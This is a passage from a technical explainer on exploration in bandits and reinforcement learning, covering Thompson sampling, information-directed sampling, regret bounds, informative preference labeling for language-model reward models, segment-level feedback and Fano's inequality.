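Perneczky, Abeille and Janz (2026), in *Variance-sensitive Thompson sampling for generalised linear bandits, revisited*, have since proved a different kind of limit for an algorithm related to Thompson sampling. It holds with high probability for each possible θ, rather than on average over a prior, and its main term shrinks with the standard deviation of the best action's reward. That standard deviation is 0.10 if the best action passes 99% of the time and 0.50 if it passes half the time, so the main term is about five times smaller in the first case.

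The learner must first warm up by trying whichever actions it knows least about. Perneczky and colleagues bound the length of this phase, but their bound grows roughly exponentially with the steepness of the problem and exceeds a million episodes in 20 dimensions with a steepness of 10. They found that two earlier proofs of similar results were flawed. It is still an open question whether a learner can skip the warm-up without recomputing its estimates from all past data in every episode.

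### Low regret is not evidence of learning

The theorem limits lost reward but doesn't measure how much the learner found out. Suppose one of ten actions passes 50.1% of the time and the others pass 50% of the time. A learner that chooses at random for 10,000 episodes loses only 9 passes on average, far below the limit of 339, yet still has almost no idea which action is best. Even a careful learner would need on the order of a million trials to detect such a small difference.

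High regret is better evidence of learning, if one knows that the learner's ratio is small. Stopping the proof before its last inequality gives

information gained about A* ≥ (Bayesian regret)² / (Γ × T).

If Thompson sampling with ten actions had a Bayesian regret of 300 over 10,000 episodes, it would have gained at least 1.8 of the 2.3 nats. With a regret of 30, the guarantee falls to 0.018 nats, although the learner may well have gained all 2.3. For example, it could have identified the best action in the first 50 episodes and stopped losing reward.

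The theorem also puts no limit on what the learner finds out about the other actions' rewards.

### The guarantee assumes a correct prior

The theorem averages regret over the learner's own prior. Even if that prior is right, the limit of 62 for a learner that is 99% sure of one action would allow a regret of about 6,200 in the 1% of cases where another action is best.

When the prior is wrong, the theorem no longer applies. *On the Prior Sensitivity of Thompson Sampling* (Liu and Li, 2015) studies a special case in which the learner gives the true model a prior probability of p. Over T episodes, worst-case regret grows like √(T/p) when p is small and like √((1 − p) × T) when p is close to 1. Ignoring constants, worst-case regret over 10,000 episodes is 1,000 for p = 1% and 10 for p = 99%. The paper also proves matching lower bounds, so a better analysis cannot remove this dependence on p.

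Small errors in the prior may also matter more in long runs. *Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning* (2021) shows that the extra loss is at most 2 × T² × (error in the prior) × (range of rewards), where T is the number of episodes and the error is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two priors give to any event. With an error of 0.001 and rewards between 0 and 1, the extra loss is at most 20 over 100 episodes. Over 10,000 episodes the formula gives 200,000, which is more than a learner could lose.

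*Active Exploration via Autoregressive Generation of Missing Data* (2024) instead measures the error in the prior by relative entropy and finds that it adds a fixed amount of loss per episode, so the extra loss grows in proportion to T rather than T². The theorem's own bound grows only as √T, so in a long enough run the allowance for a wrong prior exceeds it.

### Other learners need their own ratio

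The three-step proof holds however the learner chooses its actions, and Dong and Van Roy state the result for any policy. The derivation of the value K/2, however, uses the fact that Thompson sampling takes each action with the probability that it is the best, and a different learner can have a much larger ratio.

Suppose a learner has two actions. The first always earns 0.5. The second earns either 0.9 every time or 0 every time, and the learner considers both equally likely, so its expected reward is 0.45. A greedy learner always takes the action with the higher expected reward, which here is the first. Its expected regret is 0.2 per episode and it learns nothing, so its information ratio is infinite. Over 10,000 episodes, its Bayesian regret is 2,000.

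Thompson sampling picks each action with probability 1/2 until it has tried the second one. In the first episode, it loses 0.225 on average, slightly more than the greedy learner, but gains an average of 0.35 nats of information. Its information ratio is 0.15, and its total Bayesian regret is 0.45.

Methods closer to Thompson sampling need a separate proof as well. *Leveraging priors on distribution functions for multi-arm bandits* (2025) extends the theorem to a wider class of algorithms that match probabilities similarly, but it still has to bound the information ratio for its own algorithm. Neu and colleagues assume that the learner can sample exactly from its posterior. They leave open what happens when it can only sample approximately, as is usual in large problems.

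Gradient training, which adjusts a network's weights after each batch of rewards, is even further away. The network has no explicit posterior, and the probability that it takes an action need not match the probability that the action is best. The information in the ratio is what an ideal observer would gain from the same rewards, even if the learner doesn't use it. A method that ignores part of the evidence, as GRPO does when all 16 attempts fail, can keep losing reward after the ideal observer has nothing left to learn, and its ratio then grows without limit.

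Substituting a language model's number of training episodes into the formula with Γ = K/2 therefore does not bound that model's regret. A bound would require a proof that the training method's own information ratio stays below some number throughout the run.

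## Choose actions for what they reveal

Thompson sampling takes only actions that might be optimal. Suppose the warehouse robot had a ninth action that earns 1/(2n) when route n is the right one. This action never earns more than 1/2, so it is never optimal, but a single reward from it identifies the right route. A robot that takes it once loses 0.83 of a parcel on average, compared with 3.5 parcels under Thompson sampling, which never takes it.

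Russo and Van Roy (2014) use an example like this in *Learning to Optimize Via Information-Directed Sampling* to argue for a different rule, information-directed sampling (IDS). IDS chooses the action probabilities that minimize the information ratio, so it can take an action purely for what the result will reveal.

### The procedure

In each episode, an IDS learner does the following.

1. For every action a, it uses its posterior to calculate the expected regret, Δ(a), and the information that the result is expected to give about the optimal action, g(a).
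2. It finds the probabilities π(a) that minimise (Σ π(a) Δ(a))² / Σ π(a) g(a).
3. It draws an action at random with these probabilities and takes it.
4. It updates its posterior with the result.

When exact calculation is too hard, the learner can estimate both quantities from samples. It draws, say, 10,000 values of θ from the posterior and groups them by which action is best. The fraction of samples in each group estimates the probability that its action is optimal. The average reward of each sample's best action, minus the average reward of a, estimates Δ(a). To estimate g(a), the learner compares the results a would give in each group with those it would give over all the samples. If they hardly differ, taking a would teach the learner little about which action is best.

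Russo and Van Roy also describe a version that needs less computation. It replaces g(a) with a variance that measures how much the average reward of a differs from pile to pile. For rewards in a range of width 1, g(a) in nats is at least twice this variance, and the limits of K/2 and d/2 on the information ratio still hold.

Given the same posterior, IDS cannot have a larger information ratio than Thompson sampling, so those limits and the regret theorem also apply to IDS. This doesn't prove that IDS has less regret than Thompson sampling over a whole run, because IDS minimises the ratio one episode at a time, and two learners that take different actions soon have different posteriors.

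### Why two actions are enough

A learner with 70 actions can always minimize the ratio by randomizing over at most two of them. Each action can be plotted as a point, with its expected regret on the horizontal axis and its information on the vertical axis. Choosing randomly among actions gives a weighted average of their points, so the possible mixtures fill the smallest convex polygon containing all the points. For any given regret, the ratio is smallest where the information is greatest, which is on the polygon's upper boundary. Every point on that boundary is a mixture of the two actions at the ends of an edge. The learner can therefore find the minimum by comparing the best split for each of the 2,415 pairs of actions, instead of optimizing 70 probabilities at once.

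A small case from Russo and Van Roy shows how the split works. The learner knows that its first action passes half the time. The second passes either 75% or 25% of the time, and the learner gives the better case a probability of 0.1. Taking the first action has an expected regret of 0.025 and gives no information. Taking the second has an expected regret of 0.225 and gives 0.0485 nats. If q is the probability of taking the second action, the ratio is

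(0.025 + 0.2q)² / (0.0485q).

The ratio is infinite at q = 0 and 1.04 at q = 1. Its minimum is 0.41, at q = 1/8. Thompson sampling would use q = 1/10, which gives a ratio of 0.42, so the two methods nearly agree on this problem.

The randomness matters because a learner that always takes the same action for the same posterior would be stuck with the first action forever once it selected it, like the greedy learner described earlier. With a starting probability of 0.1, this would lose an average of 250 passes over 10,000 episodes, while always selecting the second action would lose 2,250. An IDS learner keeps trying the second action, but less often as the evidence against it grows.

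### Finding one component in 1,024

Russo and Van Roy's clearest example is a search for one rewarded component among many, where each is equally likely to be the rewarded one. With 1,024 components, the learner starts with 10 bits of uncertainty. In each episode it tests a group of components of any size. It earns 1 divided by the size of the group if the group contains the rewarded component, and nothing otherwise.

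A group of n candidates has an n/1,024 chance of earning 1/n, so its expected reward is 1/1,024 whatever its size. Since every group has the same expected regret, IDS picks the one that gives the most information, which is half of the candidates. The first episode leaves 512 candidates, the second leaves 256, and the tenth identifies the component. The Bayesian regret of this search is 9.0.

Thompson sampling tests one component at a time, because the optimal action is always a single component. The first test gives 0.011 bits instead of 1 bit. Each failure rules out only one candidate, so the search takes about 512 episodes on average, with a Bayesian regret of 511.5. In the first episode, the information ratio is 129 for Thompson sampling and 1.4 for information-directed sampling (IDS).

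The two learners have the same prior and the same reward rule, so the difference comes entirely from the questions they ask. How fast a learner can learn therefore depends on which actions are available and how it chooses among them, as well as on the number of bits per reward. The warehouse robot, for example, has no action that halves its candidates.

The reward rule also determines whether testing groups is useful. If the trainer gave nothing for any group of two or more, testing groups would reveal nothing, and IDS would have to test components one by one. Noise can also make large groups impractical to test. In a group of 512, the learner has to tell a reward of 1/512 from zero. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, it takes about 2,600 episodes to bring the typical error in the average reward down to 1/512. Testing single components would be much faster, because one episode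 is enough to tell a reward of 1 from zero.

The same idea applies to a shopping website that shows ten products per visit to a customer who belongs to one of 1,000 types. In Russo and Van Roy's version of this problem, Thompson sampling fills the page with products for a single type, because that page would be best if the customer were the type it sampled. IDS shows products for ten different types. When customers reliably choose a product meant for their type, IDS needs at most about 100 visits to identify the type, instead of 1,000.

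### Simulations on ordinary bandits

Russo and Van Roy built these examples to expose the weakness of Thompson sampling. They also ran simulations on standard problems where Thompson sampling does well. The table gives the average regret.

| Method | Ten pass/fail actions | Ten actions with Gaussian noise | Thirty actions with five features |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDS | 18.0 | not run | not run |
| IDS with variance | 18.1 | 58.4 | 29.2 |
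| Thompson sampling | 28.1 | 69.1 | 38.0 |
| Bayes UCB | 22.8 | 63.8 | 32.9 |
| Knowledge gradient | 51.0 | 65.5 | 33.2 |

Bayes UCB takes the action with the highest plausible reward, and the knowledge gradient values a trial by how much it would improve the next decision. The first two problems ran for 1,000 episodes. In the pass/fail problem, each action's pass rate was equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. For this problem, the regret theorem gives a limit of 107 for both IDS and Thompson sampling, about six times what IDS lost and four times what Thompson sampling lost.

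On the Gaussian problem, a version of GP-UCB beat IDS with a regret of 53.8, although Russo and Van Roy had first tried many settings to find its best one. IDS was also less consistent than Thompson sampling. In the worst 5% of runs on that problem, the regret of its variance version exceeded 158, compared with 127 for Thompson sampling. A trainer who cares most about avoiding a very bad run might reasonably prefer Thompson sampling.

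### Comparison with the best possible strategy

Beating other methods doesn't show how much room for improvement remains. Hirling and colleagues measured the remaining room on their two-coin problems, where they could calculate the best strategy. They discounted future rewards, and a discount factor of 0.99 means the learner effectively plans about 100 episodes ahead.

In one version, the better coin wins with probability θ and the other with probability 1 − θ. Both coins are equally informative, so IDS picks the coin with the higher expected reward, which is also the optimal strategy. For a gambler who starts with no idea which coin is better, the regret approaches 1/(4θ − 2) as the horizon grows, which is 5 lost wins if θ is 0.55.

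IDS does worse when one coin is fair and so reveals nothing. It tends to be too greedy and retreats to the fair coin while the optimal strategy would still be testing the other one. Hirling and colleagues therefore tried a family of rules that minimise

Δ / g^(1−α),

with the information term adjusted for discounting. Setting α = 1/2 gives the usual rule, and α = 1 ignores information altogether. With α = 0, the learner minimises regret per unit of information without squaring the regret. This setting came closer to the optimal strategy on most of the problems, but on some it explored too much. The best α depended on the coins and on the horizon, and nobody has a general formula for it.

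With α = 0 and no discounting, the learner in the two-action case above would take the uncertain second action in every episode, even after becoming 99% sure that it was worse. Squaring the regret lets IDS explore less as the evidence builds up.

### Wrong priors and shared causes

The guarantees for IDS average over the prior, like those for Thompson sampling. *Sparse Optimistic Information Directed Sampling* (Schwartz, Flynn and Neu, 2025) removes the need for this averaging when rewards are linear in many features but only a few features matter. It replaces the posterior with an "optimistic posterior", which gives each possible θ extra weight according to how much reward the learner's past actions would have lost if that θ were true. The learner therefore keeps considering possibilities in which it is missing out on reward.

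Their limit on regret holds for every allowed θ, so a badly chosen prior can't invalidate it. The learner must still know that rewards are linear and know the maximum number of features that can matter. Ignoring logarithmic factors, with d features of which s matter, the limit grows like √(sdT) when episodes are plentiful and like (sT)^(2/3) when features far outnumber episodes. The constants are so large that, with 20 features of which two matter, the limit falls below the greatest possible loss only after about 250,000 episodes.

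In practice the method did much better than that. Schwartz and colleagues simulated 1,000 episodes of problems with 20, 40 and 100 features, where only a tenth of the features mattered. The strongest competitor was one specialised method with 20 features and a different one with 100, while the optimistic version of IDS did well in both cases. They ran each method only ten times and used approximate samples that their proof does not cover.

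*Information-Directed Sampling for Causal Bandits* applies IDS where actions share causes. For example, a doctor may know that age and treatment both affect recovery, but not by how much. The result of one treatment then helps to estimate the results of the others. Assigning patients to an option can give more information about which option is best than observing patients who choose for themselves. If only 1% of patients choose to go untreated, a hundred observations include on average one untreated patient, while assigning no treatment provides such a case every time. In simulations on artificial problems, the paper's versions of IDS and Thompson sampling both outperformed earlier methods, including some that used the same causal knowledge.

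### Choosing which answers to show raters

Language-model developers face a similar choice when they train on human preferences. They show a human rater two answers to the same prompt and ask which is better. A reward model learns to predict these judgments, and the developers then train the language model to write answers with high predicted rewards. Each judgment, or label, costs money, so it makes sense to show raters the pairs whose labels will improve the reward model most.

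A poor answer shown to a rater does little harm because no user relies on it, so the learner can largely ignore regret while it collects labels and concentrate on information. Russo and Van Roy prove a guarantee for a bandit learner that always takes the most informative action. After T episodes, the expected regret of its best available choice is at most the regret theorem's bound divided by T, where Γ now bounds the ratio that IDS could achieve.

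Van Roy's group began testing the idea on language models in *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues, 2024). Their best method used double Thompson sampling, which draws two plausible reward models and shows the rater the answer that each one scores highest. It reached high performance with far fewer queries than a method that did not look for informative pairs, but the experiment updated only the reward model, not the language model.

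Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, trained both. They used a 9-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma model and 200,000 prompts on subjects such as writing, coding and science. To measure uncertainty, they attached an ensemble of 100 small networks, each starting from different random weights, to the reward model. The language model wrote 16 answers to each prompt. Every network predicted the rater's choice for each of the 120 possible pairs, and the algorithm selected the pair on which the predictions varied most.

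Variation between the networks' predictions is a better guide to choosing a pair than uncertainty about the outcome. If every network gives each answer a 50% chance, the rater's choice has 1 bit of entropy but provides no information about which network is right. If half of the networks give the first answer a 90% chance and the other half give it 10%, the choice provides 0.53 bits of information about which half is right. For a prompt that asked whether a comment about drinking water was positive or negative, the pair with the least variation was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the pair with the most was "positive" and "Neutral."

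This algorithm used fewer than 20,000 labels to match a standard one that had used 200,000. Asghari and colleagues measured this themselves, with simulated raters. A reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro, which Google had trained on real human choices, provided the labels and also judged the final answers. The experiment therefore shows how quickly the algorithm learned another model's preferences, and human raters could differ in ways that the simulator doesn't capture.

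The choice of pairs accounts for only part of the saving. The standard method collected all its labels on answers from the original language model, whereas the new algorithm updated the model after every 64 labels, so raters saw its improved answers. The new algorithm also added a small positive constant to each training signal, which prevented the sudden collapse in performance seen in earlier methods of this kind. Updating continually with randomly chosen pairs beat the standard method, and choosing the pairs by their variation did better still.

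Asghari and colleagues also predict a thousandfold saving with a million labels. They fitted a simple curve to each method's results and extended the standard method's curve to a billion labels, 5,000 times more than they had tested. Unlike the tenfold saving, which they measured, this prediction depends on a guess about the curve's shape. Their review of earlier research on choosing informative pairs found twofold to fivefold savings on a narrower range of prompts.

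### When seeking information goes wrong

#### Poor estimates

IDS takes much more computation than Thompson sampling. In the pass/fail simulations, IDS took 0.011 seconds per decision with ten actions and 0.19 seconds with 70, compared with about 0.00003 seconds for Thompson sampling. This difference would matter to a busy website, but not to someone training a language model on episodes that last minutes.

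The larger problem is getting the posterior right. In the two-action case, suppose the learner draws only ten samples. There is a 35% chance that the second action is better in none of them. The learner then estimates that the first action has no regret and that there is nothing left to learn. It can recover by drawing new samples in the next episode. With a fixed-size ensemble, it can't recover this way if all the networks make the same mistake, because their predictions will match and the algorithm will not query the rater about it.

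*Information-Directed Sampling for Causal Bandits* includes a term for sampling error in its regret bound. The term can become very large when little information remains to be gained, because the learner then divides by a small, uncertain number. When the gain is 0.01 nats, the paper's condition requires information estimates accurate to about 0.000006 nats to keep the error in the ratio below 1. If the learner can't rule out a gain of zero, the bound may become infinite. This is a worst-case analysis, and rough estimates may work well in practice, but the guarantee doesn't cover them.

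#### The wrong target

A learner can also estimate information accurately but seek information about the wrong thing. In another of Russo and Van Roy's examples, a shop can show a customer any selection of products. She always picks her favourite of those shown, and the shop earns 1 if it is her first choice overall, 1/2 if it is her second, 1/3 if it is her third, and so on. The best policy is to show everything, so the shop doesn't need to learn anything.

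Now suppose the learner receives a bonus for information about θ, her complete ranking. It shows everything once to find her favourite product, then removes that product to find her second favourite, and continues down the list. With 1,000 products and a bonus of 0.2 per nat, it shows her 852 inferior selections before it stops, and its regret is about 846. An IDS learner that seeks information about A* shows everything from the start.

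The ensemble method for raters has a mild form of this problem. It picks pairs of answers where the ensemble's predictions of the rater's preference differ most, and these may be pairs of bad answers that a well-trained model would never give. Taking both answers from the current language model reduces the risk, since the model writes fewer bad answers as it improves.

#### Too few episodes

IDS does not account for how many episodes remain. Russo and Van Roy add an outside option to the search among components. This option always earns 1/2 and reveals nothing. With 1,024 components, IDS searches for ten episodes instead of taking the option, and earns only about 1 in total during the search. A learner that always took the outside option would earn more in any run shorter than 18 episodes.

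In the two-action case, the second action would have to pass three times in a row before the learner expected it to be better than the first. If only three episodes remain, trying it can't increase the expected total reward. IDS still tries it with probability 1/8 in the first of them, which doubles the expected regret in that episode from 0.025 to 0.05.

The knowledge gradient uses the number of remaining episodes and explores less near the end. On the Gaussian problem with ten actions, it lost 9.2 over 10 episodes, while the variance version of IDS lost 9.8. Over 2,000 episodes it lost 80.0, compared with 68.4 for IDS, because in some runs it stopped exploring before finding the best action.

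## Handle episodes with many steps

So far, an episode has been a single choice. A real warehouse robot turns at many junctions before it reaches a shelf, and a language model may write thousands of tokens before it gets a reward. Researchers usually describe such problems as Markov decision processes (MDPs), which have four main ingredients:

- S states, which are the situations the learner can be in
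- A actions, which it can choose in each state
- transition probabilities, which give the chance of each next state and depend only on the current state and action
- a horizon, which is the number of steps in an episode, written H without brackets to keep it apart from the entropy H(X)

Rewards may come at any step, and the learner tries to maximise their expected total over the episode.

The number of policies grows exponentially with the number of situations. The earlier example with 10 states and 4 actions had 4¹⁰ policies, which took 20 bits to tell apart. If the best action also depends on how many steps remain, an episode of five steps has 50 situations, one for each combination of state and step. That makes 4⁵⁰ policies, about 10³⁰, and identifying the best one can take 100 bits. Treating each policy as a separate bandit action would give a useless limit of about 6 × 10²⁹ on the information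 ratio.

The learner also sees where each action leads. A robot that finds an aisle blocked learns that every route through that aisle fails, whatever reward it gets at the end. The 1-bit limit on a pass/fail reward does not apply to this information.

A single reward may also depend on many choices. If a robot makes 20 turns and the parcel doesn't arrive, the failure does not show which turn was wrong.

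### A lock with 20 steps

For example, a lock might open only if the learner chooses correctly between left and right at each of 20 steps. The learner considers all 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 sequences equally likely, so it needs 20 bits of information to identify the correct one. If the only feedback is a pass or a fail at the end, it can do no better than try sequences one by one without repeats, which takes about 524,000 episodes on average. After the first failure, the probability that the first choice in that sequence was correct falls only from 0.5 to 0.4999995.

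If the trainer scores every step and the episode continues after an error, one episode reveals all 20 bits. Each step has two choices, so marking one wrong shows that the other is right.

The number of attempts needed depends on whether the episode continues after an error. If it stops at the first error, the learner can test a step only after getting all the earlier ones right, and its first guess at each step is wrong half the time. On average, ten attempts fail before the lock opens. The same count applies if the trainer scores only the final result but the lock visibly jams at the first wrong choice. In that case, the first attempt gives about 2 bits, nearly all from the transitions.

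The trainer could also divide the sequence into equal segments and pass or fail each one. The learner can then search all the segments at the same time.

| Scored segments | Steps in each | Average episodes to learn the sequence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 524,000 |
| 2 | 10 | 683 |
| 4 | 5 | 26 |
| 10 | 2 | 3 |
| 20 | 1 | 1 |

A second verdict per episode reduces the search by a factor of almost 800, because each half has only 1,024 possible sequences and the learner can get the two halves right in separate attempts.

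### Why dividing the bits gives a false minimum

The first attempt at the lock passes with probability 1 in 1,048,576, so a single verdict at the end provides about 0.00002 bits on average. Dividing 20 bits by this amount gives about 978,000 episodes. This is not a lower bound on the average number of episodes needed, because the simple search above needs only 524,000 on average.

Each failure eliminates a sequence, which makes the next attempt more likely to pass. It is therefore an error to assume that later attempts are no more informative than the first. Once half the sequences are gone, an attempt provides almost twice as much information as the first. An attempt provides 0.011 bits when 1,024 sequences remain and a full bit when two remain.

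The original warehouse shows the same thing on a small scale. The robot needs 3 bits, and its first episode provides 0.54. Dividing 3 by 0.54 suggests 5.5 episodes, but on average the robot knows the right route after 4.4. A valid lower bound has to divide the bits needed by the most that any episode could provide. For the lock, that maximum is 1 bit, so the bound is only 20 episodes.

### A regret bound for information-directed sampling

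*Regret Bounds for Information-Directed Reinforcement Learning* (Hao and Lattimore, 2022) extended the analysis of IDS to MDPs. The learner chooses a policy for a whole episode, and the information ratio compares the squared expected regret of that policy with the information the episode is expected to provide. The learning target is the whole environment, meaning every transition probability. The learner knows the rewards in advance, so it gains information only about how the environment responds to its actions, not about what the trainer rewards.

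For T episodes, with rewards between 0 and 1 at each step, they prove that

Bayesian regret ≤ √(8 × S³ × A² × H⁴ × T × ln(STH)).

Doubling the horizon roughly quadruples this limit but only doubles the most the learner could lose. The result holds for any prior in which the transitions at different steps of the episode are independent.

The proof bounds the information ratio at 2SAH³ as follows.

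1. IDS minimises the ratio over all policies, so its ratio is no larger than that of Thompson sampling, which draws one environment from the posterior and follows the best policy for it throughout the episode.
2. The proof compares the true environment with an average one, whose transition probabilities are the posterior means. Given the history, the policy that Thompson sampling picks has the same distribution as the truly optimal policy, so both have the same expected value in the average environment. What remains of the regret comes from differences between the true and average environments.
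3. These differences add up step by step. Each step contributes the error in predicting the next state, measured by its effect on later reward. The Cauchy–Schwarz and Pinsker inequalities convert the errors into relative entropies, as they did for bandits.
4. The relative entropies along the learner's path sum to exactly the information that the episode provides about the environment. This step needs the independence between steps.

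The total information about the environment is at most 2S²AH × ln(STH) nats, and the three-step argument for bandits then gives a regret bound of the same form.

With 10 states, 4 actions and 5 steps, a learner can lose at most 5 units of reward per episode. The theorem's bound falls below 5 only after about 70 million episodes.

#### Targets that need less information

Hao and Lattimore also adapt Dong and Van Roy's cells to MDPs, grouping environments so that the best policy for one loses at most a small amount in any other in its group. Identifying the right group takes about SAH nats, times a logarithmic factor, which removes a factor of S from the information needed. The limit in the example then becomes informative after about 1.4 million episodes. IDS needs a slow grid search to construct the groups, but Thompson sampling gets the same limit without constructing them.

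Even with the simpler target, minimising a ratio over every policy could take time that grows exponentially with S and H. Hao and Lattimore offer a cheaper version that maximises

expected reward + λ × expected information.

The designer can reward information with a bonus at each step, proportional to how much the plausible environments differ in where an action leads. Standard planning methods can then find the best policy, and the general regret limit rises by only 22%. However, the designer must choose λ in advance, based on the planned number of episodes.

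*C-IDS* (2026) uses a similar sum but starts from the ratio of regret to information, without squaring the regret. It assumes that some policy has zero expected regret. If regret is measured against the true optimum, the lock violates this assumption until the learner knows the sequence.

### Later corrections and improvements

In *Improved Bayesian Regret Bounds for Thompson Sampling in Reinforcement Learning*, Moradipari, Pedramfar and colleagues (2023) found that the proof for the grouped target used a lemma that did not apply, and they repaired the proof for Thompson sampling. The bound for the whole environment does not depend on the faulty step. They also gave a counterexample to part of the earlier proof for linear MDPs, in which known features determine the transition probabilities.

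They then obtained a smaller limit by showing that the information ratio settles as the posterior concentrates on the true environment. This requires that the learner can eventually identify the environment, and that nearly every optimal policy sometimes takes every action in every state. The lock violates the second condition because its optimal policy never makes a wrong choice. The limit also includes a fixed amount of regret from before the ratio settles, which Moradipari and colleagues warn could dominate in practice.

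Goo and Hong (2026) removed these conditions in *Minimax-Optimality of Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning*. They proved that Thompson sampling achieves the best possible growth rate for the hardest priors, up to logarithmic factors. Their result allows unknown, random rewards and any prior, including one in which transitions at different steps are related.

The table leaves out constants and logarithms. The last column gives the number that multiplies √T in the example with 10 states, 4 actions and 5 steps.

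| Result | Growth of the limit | Multiplier of √T |
|---|---|---|
| Hao and Lattimore, whole environment | S^1.5 × A × H² × √T | 3,162 |
| Hao and Lattimore, grouped environments | S × A × H² × √T | 1,000 |
| Moradipari and colleagues, largest case | √(SA) × H² × √T | 158 |
| Goo and Hong | √(SAH³T) | 71 |

Goo and Hong's limit has a second term of S²AH², also multiplied by constants and logarithms. The logarithms increase this term more than the first. If the unspecified constants are equal, the second term in the example is larger than the first for more than ten million episodes.

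Their proof compares both the sampled environment and the true one with the transition frequencies the learner has observed. This isolates the part of the error that is hard to control, and they show that this part shrinks along with the regret. They don't use the information ratio because one prior may give a large ratio and a different prior may leave a lot to learn. Multiplying the two worst cases can then give a limit far above the regret under either prior. The result covers Thompson sampling with exact posterior samples and exact planning. It doesn't settle whether IDS can achieve the same rate, which Hao and Lattimore left open.

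### What the learner seeks and what it keeps

The regret bounds above assume that the learner remembers everything relevant. In practice, a designer must choose what the learner stores in its model or other records. Lu and colleagues treat this choice as separate from the choice of learning target, which specifies what information the learner should seek.

For the lock, the target is the correct 20-bit sequence. A learner that tries sequences in numerical order only has to store its last attempt, which also takes 20 bits. One that tries them in a random order may need a list of hundreds of thousands of failures. One that picks at random and keeps no record repeats sequences and needs 1,048,576 episodes on average, twice as many as the other two. The target and the rewards are the same in all three cases.

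Lu and colleagues illustrate the distinction with the deep Q-network (DQN), a learner originally built to play arcade games. Their simplified version stores its most recent experience in a buffer, along with the weights of a neural network that estimates the value of each action. Once an observation leaves the buffer, it can affect later choices only through the changes it has already made to the weights.

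They also describe a version that uses several networks, picking one at random and following it for a fixed number of steps before picking again. Following the same network for several steps can be essential. Suppose only two sequences for the lock remain possible, and they differ at every step. A learner that picks one and follows it to the end finds out which is correct in one episode. If it picks again at every step, it mixes the two and tests a possible sequence only about once in 524,000 episodes.

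### Scoring an episode in segments

The lock has no noise and only one correct sequence. *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback* (Du, Winnicki and colleagues, 2025) studies how much segments help more generally. Each episode of H steps is split into m equal segments, and the learner gets feedback at the end of each. It still tries to maximise the total underlying reward, which it has to infer from this feedback.

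#### Pass/fail verdicts

With binary feedback, a segment whose rewards add up to x passes with probability 1/(1 + exp(−x)). Each step's reward lies between −r and r. Du and colleagues prove an upper limit on regret that contains the factor

exp(Hr/(2m)),

and a lower bound with nearly the same exponential factor, which applies to every learner on some problems once there are enough episodes. Both grow with the square root of the number of episodes.

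The exponential arises because the pass probability hardly changes when x is far from zero. In the experiments, H was 100 and r was 0.5, so the total for an undivided episode could reach 50. Episodes with totals of 49 and 50 both pass almost every time, so the verdict does not help to tell them apart. With 20 segments, the largest total per segment is 2.5, which passes 92% of the time, so better behaviour can still raise the pass rate noticeably. Dividing the episode this way reduces the factor from about 70 billion to 3.5.

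This is the reverse of the lock's problem, where nearly every attempt fails. In both cases the verdict provides little information because the learner can predict it. The exponential also depends on the reward rule's pass mark being fixed at zero. A trainer who raised the pass mark as the learner improved could keep verdicts uncertain without dividing the episode, although the theorems do not cover that case.

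#### Summed scores

When the trainer instead reports the sum of the noisy rewards in each segment, the number of segments hardly matters. If the transitions are known, Du and colleagues prove an upper limit whose main term grows like

S × A × √(HT),

and a lower bound that grows like √(SAHT). Neither depends on m, apart from a logarithm in the upper limit. The gap between them still leaves a factor of √(SA) unexplained. They also prove a limit without this dependence on m when the learner has to discover the transitions.

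Suppose each of 100 steps adds independent noise with variance 1 to the reward. The total for the episode then has a noise variance of 100, whether the trainer reports only the total or reports all 100 rewards and the learner adds them up. The separate rewards show where in the episode the reward came from, but they don't give a more precise estimate of the total for the policy the learner just followed.

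For the lock, a summed score would be the number of correct choices. The learner can make one attempt and then change one step at a time, watching whether the score rises or falls, so it needs at most 20 episodes. With a separate score for each step, it would need only one. This reduction happens once and does not grow with the length of training, so it doesn't contradict a result about how regret grows.

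#### Simulations

Du and colleagues tested from 1 to 100 segments and ran each setting 20 times. In the binary experiments, which had 9 states, 5 actions and 30,000 episodes, regret fell rapidly as the number of segments rose. With summed scores, regret was almost flat for small numbers of segments and slightly lower for large ones. Those experiments had only 3 states and 1,000 episodes because the algorithms for summed scores take too much computation for larger problems.

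Regret per episode doesn't include the work of scoring. Over 30,000 episodes, a person who judges 20 segments per episode gives 600,000 verdicts instead of 30,000. With pass/fail verdicts on long episodes, the exponential factor can easily justify the extra work. With summed scores, the trainer would need 20 times as many scores for little benefit.

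## Find the fewest episodes that could be enough

Dividing the number of bits needed by the most bits one episode can provide gives a lower bound on the number of episodes, but only for a learner that must end up certain. Most learners can tolerate a small chance of error.

### Fano's inequality

Suppose one of n equally likely policies is the best, and the learner names one at the end of training. It may name the wrong one with probability δ. Fano's inequality limits the uncertainty that can remain once we know which policy the learner named:

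remaining uncertainty ≤ h(δ) + δ log₂(n − 1).

Scarlett and Cevher (2019), in *An Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality with Applications in Statistical Estimation*, explain the two terms as two questions. The first is whether the learner named the right policy, and answering it takes at most h(δ) bits. If the answer is no, which happens with probability δ, the second question is which of the at most n − 1 remaining candidates is right, and answering it takes at most log₂(n − 1) bits.

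With 1,024 policies and a 10% chance of error, the remaining uncertainty is at most 0.47 + 1.00 = 1.47 bits. The learner started with 10 bits of uncertainty, so it must gain at least 8.53 bits of information about the best policy. By the data-processing inequality, the feedback must contain at least that much.

Now suppose the learner can ask one yes/no question of its choice about the best policy in each episode, but one answer in ten is flipped at random. Each answer carries at most 0.53 bits, by the noise ceiling derived earlier. Sixteen answers carry at most 8.50 bits, which is just too few, so the learner needs at least 17 episodes. Scarlett and Cevher show that the same reasoning holds when each question depends on earlier answers.

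For two policies, the bound can be exact. Identifying the better one with a 10% chance of error takes 0.53 bits of information. One answer that is flipped 10% of the time provides exactly that much, and a learner that trusts this answer will err 10% of the time.

If the policies come in 64 groups of 16 near-copies and any member of the right group is good enough, the learner only has to find the group. A slightly looser version of the inequality shows that this takes at least 0.9 × log₂ 64 − 1 = 4.4 bits, or 9 episodes. By the same version, finding the exact policy takes at least 16 episodes.

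Fano's inequality gives a weak lower bound when the learner must be nearly certain. For identifying the exact policy, the bound rises only from 17 episodes at 10% error to 19 at zero error, even though no fixed number of unreliable answers can bring the error to zero.

### Why small differences cost more

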